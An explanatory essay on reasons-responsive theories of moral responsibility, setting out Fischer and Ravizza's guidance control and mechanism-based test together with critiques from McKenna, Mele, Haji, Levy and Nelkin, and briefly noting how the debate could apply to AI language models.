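# Symmetric and agent-based alternatives to mechanism-based reasons-responsiveness

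## How Fischer and Ravizza define responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers who write about free will mostly want to know when a person is morally responsible for what she did, so that praise, blame, gratitude or resentment is a fitting response. According to reasons-responsive theories, a person is responsible for an action only if she can recognise reasons for and against it and act on them. In some other theories, responsibility depends on whether the action expressed an objectionable attitude, and in others on whether it came from the person's "real self" or from the right fit between parts of her psychology. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a critical paper that tests John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory against research on autism, calls their theory, published in the 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, by far the most influential reasons-responsive theory.

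Fischer and Ravizza test whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons, not whether the person does. They require the person to have a good grasp of reasons but very little ability to act on them. In reply, Michael McKenna, and David Brink with Dana Nelkin, have built theories that attribute responsiveness to the agent and require more ability to act on reasons. The disagreement also bears on AI systems. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and then shape its behaviour with examples, feedback or rewards (post-training), so its recognition of reasons and its behaviour may come from different stages. Whether such a model counts as responsive to reasons depends on exactly what each theory requires.

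### Control and knowledge

In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) accepts the traditional view that responsibility has a control component and a knowledge component. A person can easily lack one without lacking the other. A host who pours a guest a drink, not knowing that someone has poisoned the bottle, controls her pouring but lacks knowledge. A host whose arm jerks in a seizure and knocks a knife onto the guest lacks control, whatever she knows. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions concern control, and by "recognising reasons" they mean an ability. The first host is excused because she did not know about the poison, but she has this ability, since she would see at once that the poison was a reason not to pour if she learned about it.

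The theory leaves open what responsibility itself is. Fischer mentions several possibilities. One, from P. F. Strawson, is that a responsible person is a fitting target of "reactive attitudes" such as gratitude and resentment. Another is that she has a kind of moral ledger, on which others can enter judgments of right and wrong. He thinks his conditions suit any of them. But in *Replies*, their answers to critics, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) insist that being responsible is different from being blameworthy. A person can be responsible for a morally neutral act, and even when she is a fitting target for resentment, it may be wrong, all things considered, to resent her. Calling someone responsible therefore commits them to less than a reader might expect, which makes a low bar for control easier to defend.

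Fischer distinguishes two kinds of control with a pair of driving examples. In the first, a driver steers a working car to the right, though she could have steered it left. She guides the car, which Fischer calls guidance control, and she also has the power to guide it somewhere else, which he calls regulative control. In the second, she does the same things, but a hidden fault in the steering would have sent the car to the right if she had tried any other direction. She still has guidance control, even though she could not have made the car go left, because the car goes right as a result of her steering and not because of the fault or an involuntary movement such as a sneeze. Fischer claims that guidance control is the only kind of control that responsibility requires.

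### Why the test falls on the mechanism

The driver with the faulty steering could at least have decided to turn left, or tried to. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise can say that these remaining options make her responsible. Harry Frankfurt devised a case in 1969 that seems to remove them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a close version of it. Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black wants this to happen and would prefer that Jones do it on his own, but he worries that Jones might waver. He secretly arranges to detect any sign that Jones won't shoot and, if there is one, to manipulate him into shooting. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes.

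Jones seems responsible, and it also seems that he could not have done otherwise. Defenders of the older view reply that Jones still had some alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have prompted Black to intervene. Fischer calls such alternatives mere flickers of freedom and argues, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), that they are too slight to matter. Even if having no alternatives at all would keep an agent from being responsible, it is hard to believe that he would become responsible just because he might have blushed or furrowed his brow involuntarily, prompting someone to intervene. Fischer does not think the argument decisive, and the literature on Frankfurt's case has not settled the dispute.

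The case matters a great deal to Fischer. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, and many philosophers fear that it would destroy responsibility by taking away every alternative. If responsibility does not require alternatives, determinism cannot destroy it in this way. Fischer wants this result because he thinks whether we are responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists assign the laws of nature a probability of 100 per cent or 99 per cent.

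But Frankfurt's case is also a problem for reasons-responsive theories. The natural way to find out whether Jones responds to reasons is to vary the reasons and see what he does. Suppose that, without Black, Jones would lower the gun if a child walked into the room. Black would make him shoot at the first hesitation, so Jones shoots Smith whatever reasons he has. Jones is therefore unresponsive when tested in his actual circumstances, and a theory that ties responsibility to responsiveness implies that he is not responsible.

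Fischer and Ravizza keep both the case and the theory by asking whether the mechanism that produced Jones's action responds to reasons, rather than whether Jones does. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way an action comes about, not a separate object inside the agent. Jones's shot came about through ordinary practical reasoning. Had Black stepped in, it would have come about through manipulation of Jones's brain, which is a different mechanism. The test therefore holds ordinary practical reasoning fixed and changes the reasons. Jones then lowers the gun when the child appears, so the mechanism that actually produced the shot is responsive, and Jones can be responsible for the shot.

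The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends leaving Black out of the test, which may look like a convenient exception, on the ground that he played no part in producing the shot, so a test without him still covers everything that did. Similarly, a wine glass packed in foam is fragile even though it cannot break there, and we establish its fragility by asking what would happen to it outside the foam. Possible scenarios likewise reveal a property of the process that actually operated, without implying that Jones could have escaped Black. (Nelkin and some others go further and hold that Jones was able to do otherwise.) Leaving Black out does create a difficulty, because the theory now requires a way to tell when two actions come from the same kind of mechanism. Fischer assumes only that people have intuitions about the clear cases.

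### The definitions

In "Moral Responsibility for Actions," the third chapter of their book, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) place the degree of responsiveness a mechanism needs between two standards that they reject.

Strong responsiveness is the more demanding of these. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, in every possible scenario where it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise (reason strong enough to justify acting otherwise), the agent recognises that reason and chooses and acts accordingly. This is too strict a requirement for responsibility. A weak-willed shoplifter knows that he should not steal but gives in to a desire to steal that he could have resisted. He recognised a sufficient reason and failed to act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, weakness of will would always be an excuse, and hardly anyone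 thinks that it is.

Weak responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza used as a first approximation in the previous chapter, is the opposite extreme. It requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason and does otherwise. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates the flaw in this requirement with the example of a second shoplifter, who would hold back in just one possible situation. In that situation, a teenager at the café next door is reading the novel *Ham on Rye*, which the shoplifter would take as a reason not to steal. He meets the requirement, but this single odd exception does not suggest that he is in control of himself. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

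Fischer and Ravizza solve this problem by dividing responsiveness into two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise the reasons for and against an action. Reactivity is the ability to translate recognised reasons into choice and then into conduct. The weak-willed shoplifter has ample receptivity but fails, on this occasion, to use his reactivity. The reader of other people's novels has an unintelligible grasp of what counts as a reason. A theory that sets separate standards for the two abilities can hold the shoplifter responsible and excuse the reader.

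Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the resulting definitions clause by clause. Slightly reworded, they run as follows.

- An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is (1) the agent's own and (2) moderately reasons-responsive.
- A mechanism counts as moderately reasons-responsive when, and only when, it meets two conditions: (1) its receptivity is regular or better, and takes in some moral reasons; and (2) its reactivity is weak or better, and need not extend to moral reasons.
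- A mechanism is regularly receptive if and only if (1) there are possible scenarios in which (i) the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, (ii) a mechanism of the same kind operates, and (iii) the agent recognises that reason; and (2) these scenarios make up an understandable pattern.
- A mechanism is weakly reactive if and only if, in at least one possible scenario, (i) to (iii) all hold and (iv) the agent chooses and does otherwise for that reason.

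Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be the agent's own. This deals with manipulation, since a hypnotist or surgeon could secretly install a mechanism that responds to reasons. On their account, a person makes a mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which involves coming to see herself in certain ways, such as someone whose choices have effects in the world.

Moderate responsiveness uses the same test of action as weak responsiveness, but its test of recognition differs from those of both rejected standards. In every row of the table, the mechanism stays the same across scenarios.

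| Standard | When the agent must recognise sufficient reasons | When the agent must act on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | In every scenario | In every scenario |
| Moderate | Across an understandable pattern of scenarios | In at least one scenario |
| Weak | In at least one scenario | In at least one scenario |

Todd and Tognazzini use a concert ticket to show what the pattern adds. Someone buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. We can test her receptivity by keeping her mechanism fixed and raising the price. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. This is one scenario of the kind clause (1) describes. But suppose that if the ticket had cost $6 million, she would not have recognised the price as a sufficient reason. Only the price has changed, so anyone who understands why $5 million is too much should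 see that $6 million is too. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless some story makes sense of this difference, she is not responsible for buying the ticket.

This verdict is striking because her actual purchase, at $50, was ordinary. It makes sense only if her odd answers about $5 million and $6 million are evidence about the process she used at $50. If she cannot see that a stronger reason of the same sort must also be sufficient, she was probably not weighing the price as a reason at all, even when she happened to get it right.

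Fischer and Ravizza propose an imaginary interview for deciding whether a pattern is understandable. A third party questions the agent about actual and hypothetical situations and tries to make sense of the answers, looking for signs that the agent sees how reasons fit together and why one outweighs another. The interviewer must take the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs into account, so a buyer who wrongly believed that the orchestra refunds any payment above $5.5 million would have an understandable pattern. The pattern must also be at least minimally grounded in reality, because coherent answers can still be deluded. Fischer and Ravizza allow for mistakes and leave it to judgment how much regularity to require. This is realistic, but it means that the definition gives no sharp line between a responsible person with blind spots and someone whose grasp of reasons is too patchy.

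### Why one scenario is enough for action

Reactivity needs no such pattern. Suppose a different ticket buyer recognises every excessive price as a sufficient reason not to buy. She would still buy at $1 million or $6 million, and only at $5 million would she walk away because of the price. Her conduct is as peculiar as the first buyer's grasp of prices, but her mechanism is weakly reactive because there is one possible case in which she acts on a sufficient reason. Since her receptivity is excellent, the mechanism is also moderately responsive. The asymmetry thesis is that responsibility requires a pattern in recognising reasons but only a single possible success in acting on them. An addict with a truly irresistible urge, whom no reason could move, fails even the test of weak reactivity, and Fischer and Ravizza count him as not responsible for giving in (provided that he was not responsible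 for becoming addicted).

The difference in treatment rests on Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. For example, putting a wallet back on the table is the same act whether a person does it from fear of arrest or out of pity for the owner, so if she can do it for the first reason, it is natural to think that she could do it for the second. Fischer allows, however, that an agent who can react to any reason may have great difficulty doing so in a particular context.

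Responsibility ultimately depends on the reason that the agent actually had. The shoplifter must have been able to see why he should leave this item on this shelf, and able to leave it there for that reason. Merely possible scenarios serve as evidence of those abilities. Recognising a reason in one such scenario is poor evidence, because a person can see the force of one reason and miss the force of another. Only a pattern of recognition makes it plausible that she has what Fischer and Ravizza call the "cognitive power" to recognise the reason in front of her. They think that one success is good evidence of the "executive power" to react to that reason, because they take this power to be the same whatever the reason.

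The inference depends on the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Without that claim, the second buyer's refusal at $5 million would be no sign that she could have refused at $6 million, and a pattern would be needed in her conduct as much as in her judgment. The example of the weak-willed shoplifter does not remove that need. It shows that responsible people sometimes fail to act on reasons they recognise, which rules out requiring perfect reactivity but not requiring that they act on such reasons fairly often.

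The definition of moderate responsiveness has a second asymmetry, which concerns the kind of reason involved. Some of the reasons the agent can recognise must be moral, but the reasons she would act on need not be. For example, a thief might understand that stealing wrongs the shopkeeper, but not be stopped by this in any possible scenario, though he would put the goods back if he saw a police officer at the door. He satisfies both clauses, because he recognises moral reasons and reacts to at least one reason of another kind. Someone equally sensitive to the police who could not recognise any moral reason would fail the first clause and would lack guidance control.

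The "all of a piece" claim also supports this asymmetry. If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to all, then the thief's response to the police officer shows that he was able to respond to the shopkeeper's claim on him, and we don't need a scenario in which he does. Strictly, the claim conflicts with my description of him, since if he can act on a reason, he presumably does act on it in some possible scenario.

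Alfred Mele was among the first critics to attack the claim that one possible success is enough. Fischer later called the "all of a piece" doctrine "not entirely uncontentious" and said he could accept a more demanding test of reactivity without giving up the main features of the theory.

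## How much ability to act on reasons responsibility requires

Michael McKenna objects that Fischer and Ravizza infer too much in their one-success test. If a mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason in a single possible scenario, they conclude that it can react to any reason the agent recognises. McKenna raised this objection in two reviews of their book, in 2000 and 2001, and again in *Reasons reactivity and incompatibilist intuitions* (2005), where he also proposed a solution.

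### The case against a single success

An example in Fischer and Ravizza's own book challenges this inference. Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu. He keeps taking it despite ordinary reasons to stop, but a strong enough reason would give him more energy or focus, and then he would resist. This seems to show that Brown's mechanism can react to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza conclude instead that the strong reason brings a different mechanism into operation. On their reading, Brown's ordinary mechanism does not have a partial ability to react, so the example does not contradict the claim that reactivity is all of a piece.

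McKenna restates his objection in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. He finds no basis in the example for saying that the mechanism has changed. A single mechanism with a limited ability to act on reasons would explain Brown's behaviour just as well.

1. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, someone is responsible for ignoring a reason only if the mechanism she acted on was able to react to that reason.
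2. Weak reactivity requires only that the mechanism react to some sufficient reason in some possible scenario, and this may be a different and much stronger reason.
3. A mechanism may be able to react only to reasons above a certain strength.
4. Such a mechanism would pass the test of weak reactivity even if the agent's actual reason fell below that strength.
5. Passing the test therefore does not show that the mechanism was able to react to the actual reason.

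Fischer and Ravizza accept the first two steps, so they have to reject the third. They do this by treating what looks like one limited mechanism as two. Unless they have an independent way of telling mechanisms apart, this makes their claim true by definition, because they can redescribe any counterexample as a switch between mechanisms.

Ishtiyaque Haji's theory offers an independent way to identify mechanisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Haji identifies the mechanism with the desire that immediately leads to the action. He counts a desire as the same across scenarios only if it has the same "motivational base", the positive and negative elements that together give it its strength. A severe addict's desire for the drug has such a strong base that only reasons like the fear of immediate death can override it, so he acts on a different sort of mechanism from an ordinary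 person. McKenna thinks Fischer and Ravizza could welcome this as a friendly amendment. But Haji's account excuses the addict because his mechanism reacts to too few good reasons. That verdict is plausible, but it depends on a stricter test than Fischer and Ravizza's own. Their test of weak reactivity requires a reaction to only one sufficient reason, so an addict who would stop only to save his life passes it.

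Requiring agents to act on reasons in more possible situations would not by itself repair the test. McKenna imagines that Edwina fails to help Edward, who has lost his toes, and that she would have helped him only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap. This is a single odd exception, like the shoplifter's respect for readers of *Ham on Rye*. If she would also have helped had Edward just been singing a Beatles song, or had he smelled of garlic, she would help in many more possible situations, but her grasp of why anyone should help an injured man would be just as perverse. Fischer and Ravizza make the same observation about multiplying scenarios.

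With a small change, the example applies to action too. Suppose that Edwina sees in every scenario that Edward's injury is a sufficient reason to help him, but would act on it only if he were wearing the cap. She doesn't think that the cap matters. She meets Fischer and Ravizza's definition, and in the one scenario where she helps, she acts on the same reason that she actually has. It is still hard to believe that she controls whether she helps, because the link between her judgment and her conduct depends on something that has nothing to do with reasons. So a single success can mislead either because it involves a much stronger reason than the actual one, as in Brown's case, or because it is a fluke.

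### Why weak reactivity helps the incompatibilist

Incompatibilists think that determinism would make responsibility impossible, and Brown's case gives them a natural way to explain why. He recognised a reason not to take the drug but did not act on it. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature had already settled that he would not, so he can complain that it is unfair to hold him responsible for ignoring that reason.

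Fischer (2006), in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, grants that under determinism Brown could not have acted on the reason, but answers that Brown's choice came from a mechanism with the general power to respond differently to that same reason. He presents this as a middle position that requires less than the ability to do otherwise in the actual circumstances, but more than R. Jay Wallace's view, which requires only that the agent have the right general capacity when she acts.

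McKenna's argument is a problem for this middle position. Weak reactivity is supposed to show that Brown's mechanism could respond to the reason he had, but the evidence for this may be a response to some other reason. Incompatibilists have never denied that a determined process can turn out differently when its inputs differ. If a compatibilist can say only that Brown would have stopped for a much stronger reason, she has not answered the complaint about the reason he had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that a mechanism able to react only to some reasons would cause trouble for a compatibilist theory like theirs.

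McKenna's solution is very close to Haji's suggestion that we keep the agent's actual reason fixed and vary the beliefs that surround it. Edwina's reason is that Edward is hurt. We ask whether she would act on it if she believed that stopping would make her miss a train, that Edward had once been rude about her, or that he would never thank her. If she would help him because he is hurt in a good range of these scenarios, her mechanism can act on that reason, and her actual failure looks like ordinary weakness or indifference. If she would help only when he wears the cap, her failure looks like an inability.

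This test concerns the right reason, and a compatibilist can use it because it does not require that Edwina could have acted differently with exactly the same past. A stubborn incompatibilist will reply that being able to act on a reason with different beliefs is not the same as being able to act on it with the beliefs one had. Varying the beliefs does not refute the incompatibilist, but it removes the extra argument that weak reactivity gave her.

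But the beliefs cannot vary too freely. If Edwina believed that Edward would bleed to death without her, his injury would be a far stronger reason than the one she actually had, and the old problem would return. The test also needs a standard for when a change of belief leaves the same mechanism operating. McKenna looks for one in how morally competent people interpret their own and other people's actions as showing a certain moral quality of will, such as kindness or indifference.

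### Mele's agoraphobe

Alfred Mele attacked weak reactivity in 2000 with the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so powerful that he has not left his house in ten years. His family has often tried to persuade him to go out and offered him many incentives. He stays home even on the day of his daughter's wedding. But Fred fears raging fires more than going outside, and if there had been one in his house that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. Mele assumes that Fred is not responsible for having the phobia.

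Fred appears to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. He can see that the wedding is a sufficient reason to go out, and his phobia need not distort his grasp of reasons in general, so his receptivity is good. He would also recognise the fire as a sufficient reason to go out, and would leave because of it. This one scenario makes his mechanism weakly reactive. Yet Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding when it would take something as frightening as a fire to make him go out.

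Mele adds that even in extreme cases of phobia or addiction, we can usually imagine some reason that would move the person. If so, Fred's case is not unusual. Nearly everyone with a severe compulsion would pass the test of weak reactivity, so the test would rarely excuse the people whom a theory of control most needs to distinguish from other people.

Fred's case also shows that an understandable pattern of action is not enough for responsibility. If a fire would drive him out, a flood or a gas leak presumably would too, while parties, job offers and funerals would not. Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer would find this pattern coherent, because Fred goes out when staying in frightens him more. To excuse him, a theory must require a responsible agent to react to a wide enough range of reasons, or to reasons like the one he actually had. Varying Fred's beliefs tests whether he meets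 the second requirement. His reason to go out is the wedding, and ten years of failed persuasion suggest that he would stay at home whatever he believed about the traffic, the guests or the length of the service.

### Responsible but not blameworthy

Fischer and Ravizza replied to Mele in the same year, without trying to show that Fred fails their test. They compare him with two people who lack control, one whose urges are truly irresistible and one whose brain somebody else is manipulating. Fred's urges are strong but not irresistible, and Fischer and Ravizza call him responsible to mark this important difference. But they would not call him blameworthy for missing the wedding, and they suggest that a theory of blame could use the fact that he needs such a drastic incentive. They therefore agree with Mele about how to treat Fred, and part of the dispute is over whether to call him responsible.

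Fischer later described responsibility as the "gateway" to praiseworthiness and blameworthiness. A person needs only minimal control to be responsible. Whether she deserves blame then depends on other things, including how she acquired her values and how difficult it was to resist her desires. His example is a woman who kills her spouse after long and brutal abuse, under considerable coercion that falls short of compulsion. Fischer finds it plausible that she is responsible and has done wrong but is not blameworthy, though he admits the case is contentious.

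Derk Pereboom, one of the critics Fischer was answering, does not accept this separation. He argues that, in the sense of responsibility that matters to the free will debate, someone who is responsible for an action and understands that it is wrong deserves blame for it. If Pereboom is right, Fischer must either blame Fred, assuming it was wrong to miss the wedding, or stop calling him responsible. If Fischer is right, weak reactivity may be enough for responsibility, but we still need an account of how much ability to act on reasons blameworthiness requires. Fischer and Ravizza's own verdict on Fred implies that it requires more than a single possible scenario in which the person acts on a reason to do otherwise.

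Their reply also assumes that Fred could have resisted his fear for the sake of the wedding, because he would have overcome it in a fire. But a fire would give him a much stronger reason, and the fact that he would respond to it doesn't show that he could respond to a weaker one. Fischer and Ravizza address this gap in a footnote, where they claim that reactivity is all of a piece and infer that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had. Mele's example is a reason to doubt that claim, so the footnote is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares his view of Fred.

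The footnote also fits badly with what Fischer and Ravizza said about Brown, where they took the extra energy or focus that comes with a strong reason as a sign of a different mechanism. A fire in his house would give Fred a very strong reason to leave, and surely more energy and focus too. If the fire brings a different mechanism into operation, his escape is no evidence about the mechanism that kept him at home, and he may not be even weakly reactive. If it does not, they need to explain why a strong reason changes the mechanism in Brown's case but not in Fred's.

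### What Fischer conceded in 2006

By 2006, Fischer was no longer sure how to judge Fred's case. He still doubted that it counted decisively against the theory, because he thought responsibility was "messy around the edges" and expected even a good theory to give some uncomfortable results there. But he was open to Mele's suggestion that he "beef up" reactivity so that people with maladies as severe as Fred's would not meet the requirement. The refined theory would have "spheres of responsiveness". A mechanism that reacted only in the outer spheres, where the reasons are as extreme as a fire, might not be responsive enough for responsibility. He did not try to say exactly how responsive a mechanism must be.

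Todd and Tognazzini take Fischer to have argued that the fundamentals of the theory can survive without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Fischer's own wording is more cautious. He says in a footnote that the spheres are consistent with the claim, since an agent who can react to any reason may find it very hard to do so in a particular context. On this reading, the spheres measure how hard it is to react and do not divide the ability itself. Still, Todd and Tognazzini are right that the theory can do without the claim. The main features that Fischer wants to keep are that responsibility is compatible with determinism, that it depends on the agent's history and on how she sees herself, and that it is a matter of the responsiveness of her own mechanism. None of these depends on the claim, and the asymmetry thesis is not among them.

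A weaker form of the asymmetry would still let one success be enough, but only if it lies in an inner sphere. This would rule out Fred, whose only successes involve extreme danger, but not the Edwina who sees that she should help and yet acts only when Edward wears the Yankees cap. A scenario in which Edward happens to have one on is very close to the actual one, so she would pass the refined test with her single success. Only a requirement that her successes form a sensible pattern rules her out.

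Fischer's other commitments support the same conclusion. He wrote in 2006 that the mechanism must have the power to respond differently to the actual reason, and in 2010 he still called this an important part of the account. Unless reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, the evidence for this power has to come from scenarios that contain the actual reason or very similar reasons. Fischer would then need a pattern of action, just as he needs a pattern of recognition.

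A defender of the asymmetry might answer that recognition must matter more, because we excuse people who cannot see a reason and blame people who see it and fail to act. But this compares an inability with a mere failure. We also excuse an addict who cannot act on the reasons he sees, and we often blame a driver who could have noticed a red light and did not. The contrast largely disappears when we compare inability with inability, or failure with failure. The defender can still point out that people with good judgment often fail to act on it, so a realistic theory may accept a less regular pattern in what people do than in what they recognise.

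### Three kinds of symmetry

It can therefore be misleading to call a view like McKenna's symmetric, because patterned reactivity guarantees only that receptivity and reactivity are symmetric in pattern. That means each has to extend over an understandable range of scenarios. The two might still be asymmetric in strength, if they don't have to reach the same degree, or in moral content, if only one has to extend to moral reasons.

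McKenna suggests that Fischer and Ravizza make reactivity strong enough to meet his objections. However strong that is, he says, it can still be weaker than receptivity. Mele pointed out to him that it would be hard to say how much weaker, and McKenna agrees that Fischer and Ravizza have to work this out, because they claim to give necessary and sufficient conditions for guidance control.

Suppose a shoplifter has sufficient reason not to steal in each of a hundred possible scenarios. He recognises the reason in 95 of them and holds back in 60, and his lapses come mostly when he is short of money or showing off to friends. Both his recognition and his restraint follow an intelligible pattern. If responsibility required his conduct to match his judgment, he would fail the test, but he could pass it by recognising the reason in only 60 scenarios. A theory should avoid that result. It could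 do so by setting the same minimum for recognising reasons and for acting on them, but nothing in McKenna's argument requires the two minimums to be equal.

Symmetry of moral content is a further question. Suppose the thief who would put the goods back if he saw a police officer would also do so for a camera, a guard or an alarm, but never because of what the shopkeeper would lose. He then reacts to a clear and fairly wide pattern of reasons, none of them moral. Anyone who gives up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece must either find another ground for holding him responsible or also require some reactivity to moral reasons.

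Fischer requires that the agent's mechanism be able to react to the actual reason to do otherwise, which would decide some of these cases without a general rule about moral reasons. When the cameras are off and the guard is at lunch, the shopkeeper's loss may be the thief's only sufficient reason not to steal. The thief is then responsible for the theft only if his mechanism can react to that loss, and his long record of responding to cameras is poor evidence that it can.

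## Whether responsiveness belongs to agents or to mechanisms

Whether the thief's mechanism can react to the shopkeeper's loss depends partly on what we take his mechanism to be. Fischer and Ravizza's tests hold the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, so describing it more broadly or narrowly changes which scenarios the test includes. They assume that each action has one natural mechanism to pick out, but they offer no general way to find it. McKenna complained about this in his 2001 review of their book. He argued for attributing responsiveness to agents instead in his 2013 chapter "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms."

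### One action, two mechanisms

Suppose Daniel quarrels with his brother and, in a rage, throws his brother's violin off a balcony. Once he is this angry, no reason would stop him. When he is calm, or merely irritated, he acts on good reasons about as often as most people do.

Whether Daniel is responsible for throwing the violin depends on how we describe his mechanism. One might call it practical reasoning, because he wanted to hurt his brother, saw a way to do it and took it. Practical reasoning also operates when he is calm, so the test can include calm scenarios. In one of them, his brother mentions a concert the next day, and Daniel puts the violin back in its case. The mechanism is therefore responsive, and Daniel had the control that responsibility requires. But one might also call the mechanism practical reasoning in a rage. Then only scenarios in which he is equally angry count,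 and he throws the violin in all of them. The mechanism fails even the test of weak reactivity, so Daniel is not responsible.

Other descriptions of the mechanism would settle far too many cases. If the mechanism is simply "the workings of Daniel's brain," almost every compulsion will pass the test. McKenna noted in his review that we can hardly hold a mechanism fixed across scenarios if the finest physical details of the brain define it. Even noticing a new reason would change those details. Fischer and Ravizza can also reject descriptions that include the action itself, such as "reasoning that ends in throwing a violin," since that mechanism has the same result by definition. None of this helps us choose between the two descriptions of Daniel.

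If we rely on intuition to choose a description, our sense of which one is natural may simply follow our sense of whether Daniel is to blame, and the test would then add nothing. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of Brown, the Plezu addict, raises the same suspicion, because they took his burst of energy as a sign of a new mechanism when their theory needed one.

It seems much easier to keep track of agents. Daniel is the same man whether he is furious or calm, and an agent-based test asks only whether he responds to reasons. (With an AI system, it may be less obvious what the agent is.)

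### Why Frankfurt's case is a problem for agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the agent-based version the most natural way to understand a reasons-responsive theory, but Frankfurt's case is a problem for it. Jones would shoot Smith whatever reasons he had, because Black would make him do it if he didn't do it on his own. This led Fischer and Ravizza to test whether the mechanism that produces the action, rather than the agent, is responsive to reasons.

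The encyclopedia's example has the same structure. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo, and would gladly put it down if Jimi Hendrix asked him to play his electric guitar. But Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon who wants to hear the banjo, will manipulate Zappa at the first sign that he is about to stop. Zappa never thinks of stopping, so Garcia does nothing.

McKenna's later chapter *Reasons-Responsiveness, Frankfurt Examples, and the Free Will Ability* describes two ways reasons-responsive theorists deal with the problem. Some, like Nelkin, reject Frankfurt's argument. Others try to show that the agent is still responsive in the relevant way even with the intervener standing by, and this second approach is the one open to McKenna.

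### Testing the agent without the intervener

In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, Jingbo Hu counts McKenna, Fischer and Ravizza among the philosophers who accept an "actual-sequence view," on which an action's freedom depends only on how the action actually came about. Hu also cites McKenna to support the claim that this actual sequence can include dispositions, such as a glass's fragility or a person's tendency to listen to reasons. An agent-based theorist who accepts both claims can say that Garcia leaves Zappa's dispositions as they were, and can test them without Garcia. If we add McKenna's demand for patterned reactivity and his proposal to vary the agent's beliefs, we can reconstruct his position as a test that uses the scenarios meeting four conditions.

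1. The agent has the same capacities for recognising reasons and acting on them.
2. She has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and it is the reason she actually had or one very like it.
3. Her other beliefs and her surroundings may differ, so long as this does not make the reason much stronger.
4. Anyone who stood ready to intervene but never did so is absent.

She is responsive if, across an understandable range of these scenarios, she recognises the reason and acts on it.

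The fourth condition excludes scenarios in which Garcia takes control of Zappa, because what happens in them is evidence of Garcia's powers, not Zappa's. Without Garcia, Zappa puts down the banjo when Hendrix asks, when a neighbour complains, or when his hand starts to hurt. He therefore passes the test, and McKenna doesn't have to claim that Zappa could have stopped playing that afternoon.

We treat other dispositions in the same way. Suppose a sorcerer watches over a porcelain cup, ready to make it bouncy the moment it hits the floor. The cup would not break if dropped, but it is still fragile, because the sorcerer has not yet done anything to it. This case is closer to Frankfurt's than that of a glass packed in foam, because the foam is already touching the glass, while the sorcerer, like Garcia, is only waiting to intervene.

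The mechanism-based test also leaves out Garcia. The argument for leaving him out is that he played no part in producing the action, and agent-based theorists can make the same argument. If they are allowed to leave him out too, Frankfurt's case gives no reason to prefer mechanisms.

Neil Levy thinks that neither side may ignore the intervener. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces one who would help the agent. Suppose that a woman who is terrified of deep water sees a child drowning. If she decided to swim out, a hidden surgeon would calm her through a device in her brain, and she would reach the child. She walks on, so the surgeon does nothing. Levy argues that a helper who never acts can still affect which capacities an agent has. If so, he sees no principled reason to ignore a hinderer who never acts, and we are not entitled to assume that Jones, in Frankfurt's original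 case, keeps the capacities that responsibility requires.

McKenna could answer by leaving out the surgeon as well. The woman then lacks the capacity to save the child, although she was able to try and may be responsible for not trying. Saying that she lacks the capacity is a little awkward, because she would have succeeded if she had tried. But we accept something similar about the cup, which is fragile although it would survive a fall.

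### Nelkin's reply

Nelkin gives a more direct answer in her 2011 book *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, arguing that an intervener who never acts does not interfere with the agent's ability. On her account, someone is able to do something if she has the necessary capacities and nothing interferes with her using them. Jones has the capacity to lower his gun. Black would interfere if Jones hesitated, but Jones does not hesitate, so Black does not interfere and Jones is able to lower the gun. If Nelkin is right, the case was never a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and she does not need to remove Black from it.

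She has a reason to want this stronger conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view as related to Susan Wolf's. Wolf holds that blameworthy people must have been able to do otherwise but praiseworthy people need not have been. She argues that someone who cannot help acting well would not become freer by gaining an ability to act irrationally, but that it would be unreasonable to blame someone who was unable to act as reason required. On a theory of this kind, someone can be praiseworthy for a kindness even if they had no alternative, but Jones, whom nearly everyone wants to blame for murdering Smith, is blameworthy only if he could have done otherwise.

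Other obstacles can be idle too, which is a problem for Nelkin's answer. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room and stays because he enjoys the company, without knowing about the lock. He never tries the door, so the lock never stops him, but hardly anyone would say he could leave. Nelkin could reply that the lock already bars his way, while Black would have to do something first. But it isn't clear why this difference should matter to Jones, who will end up shooting Smith whatever he tries.

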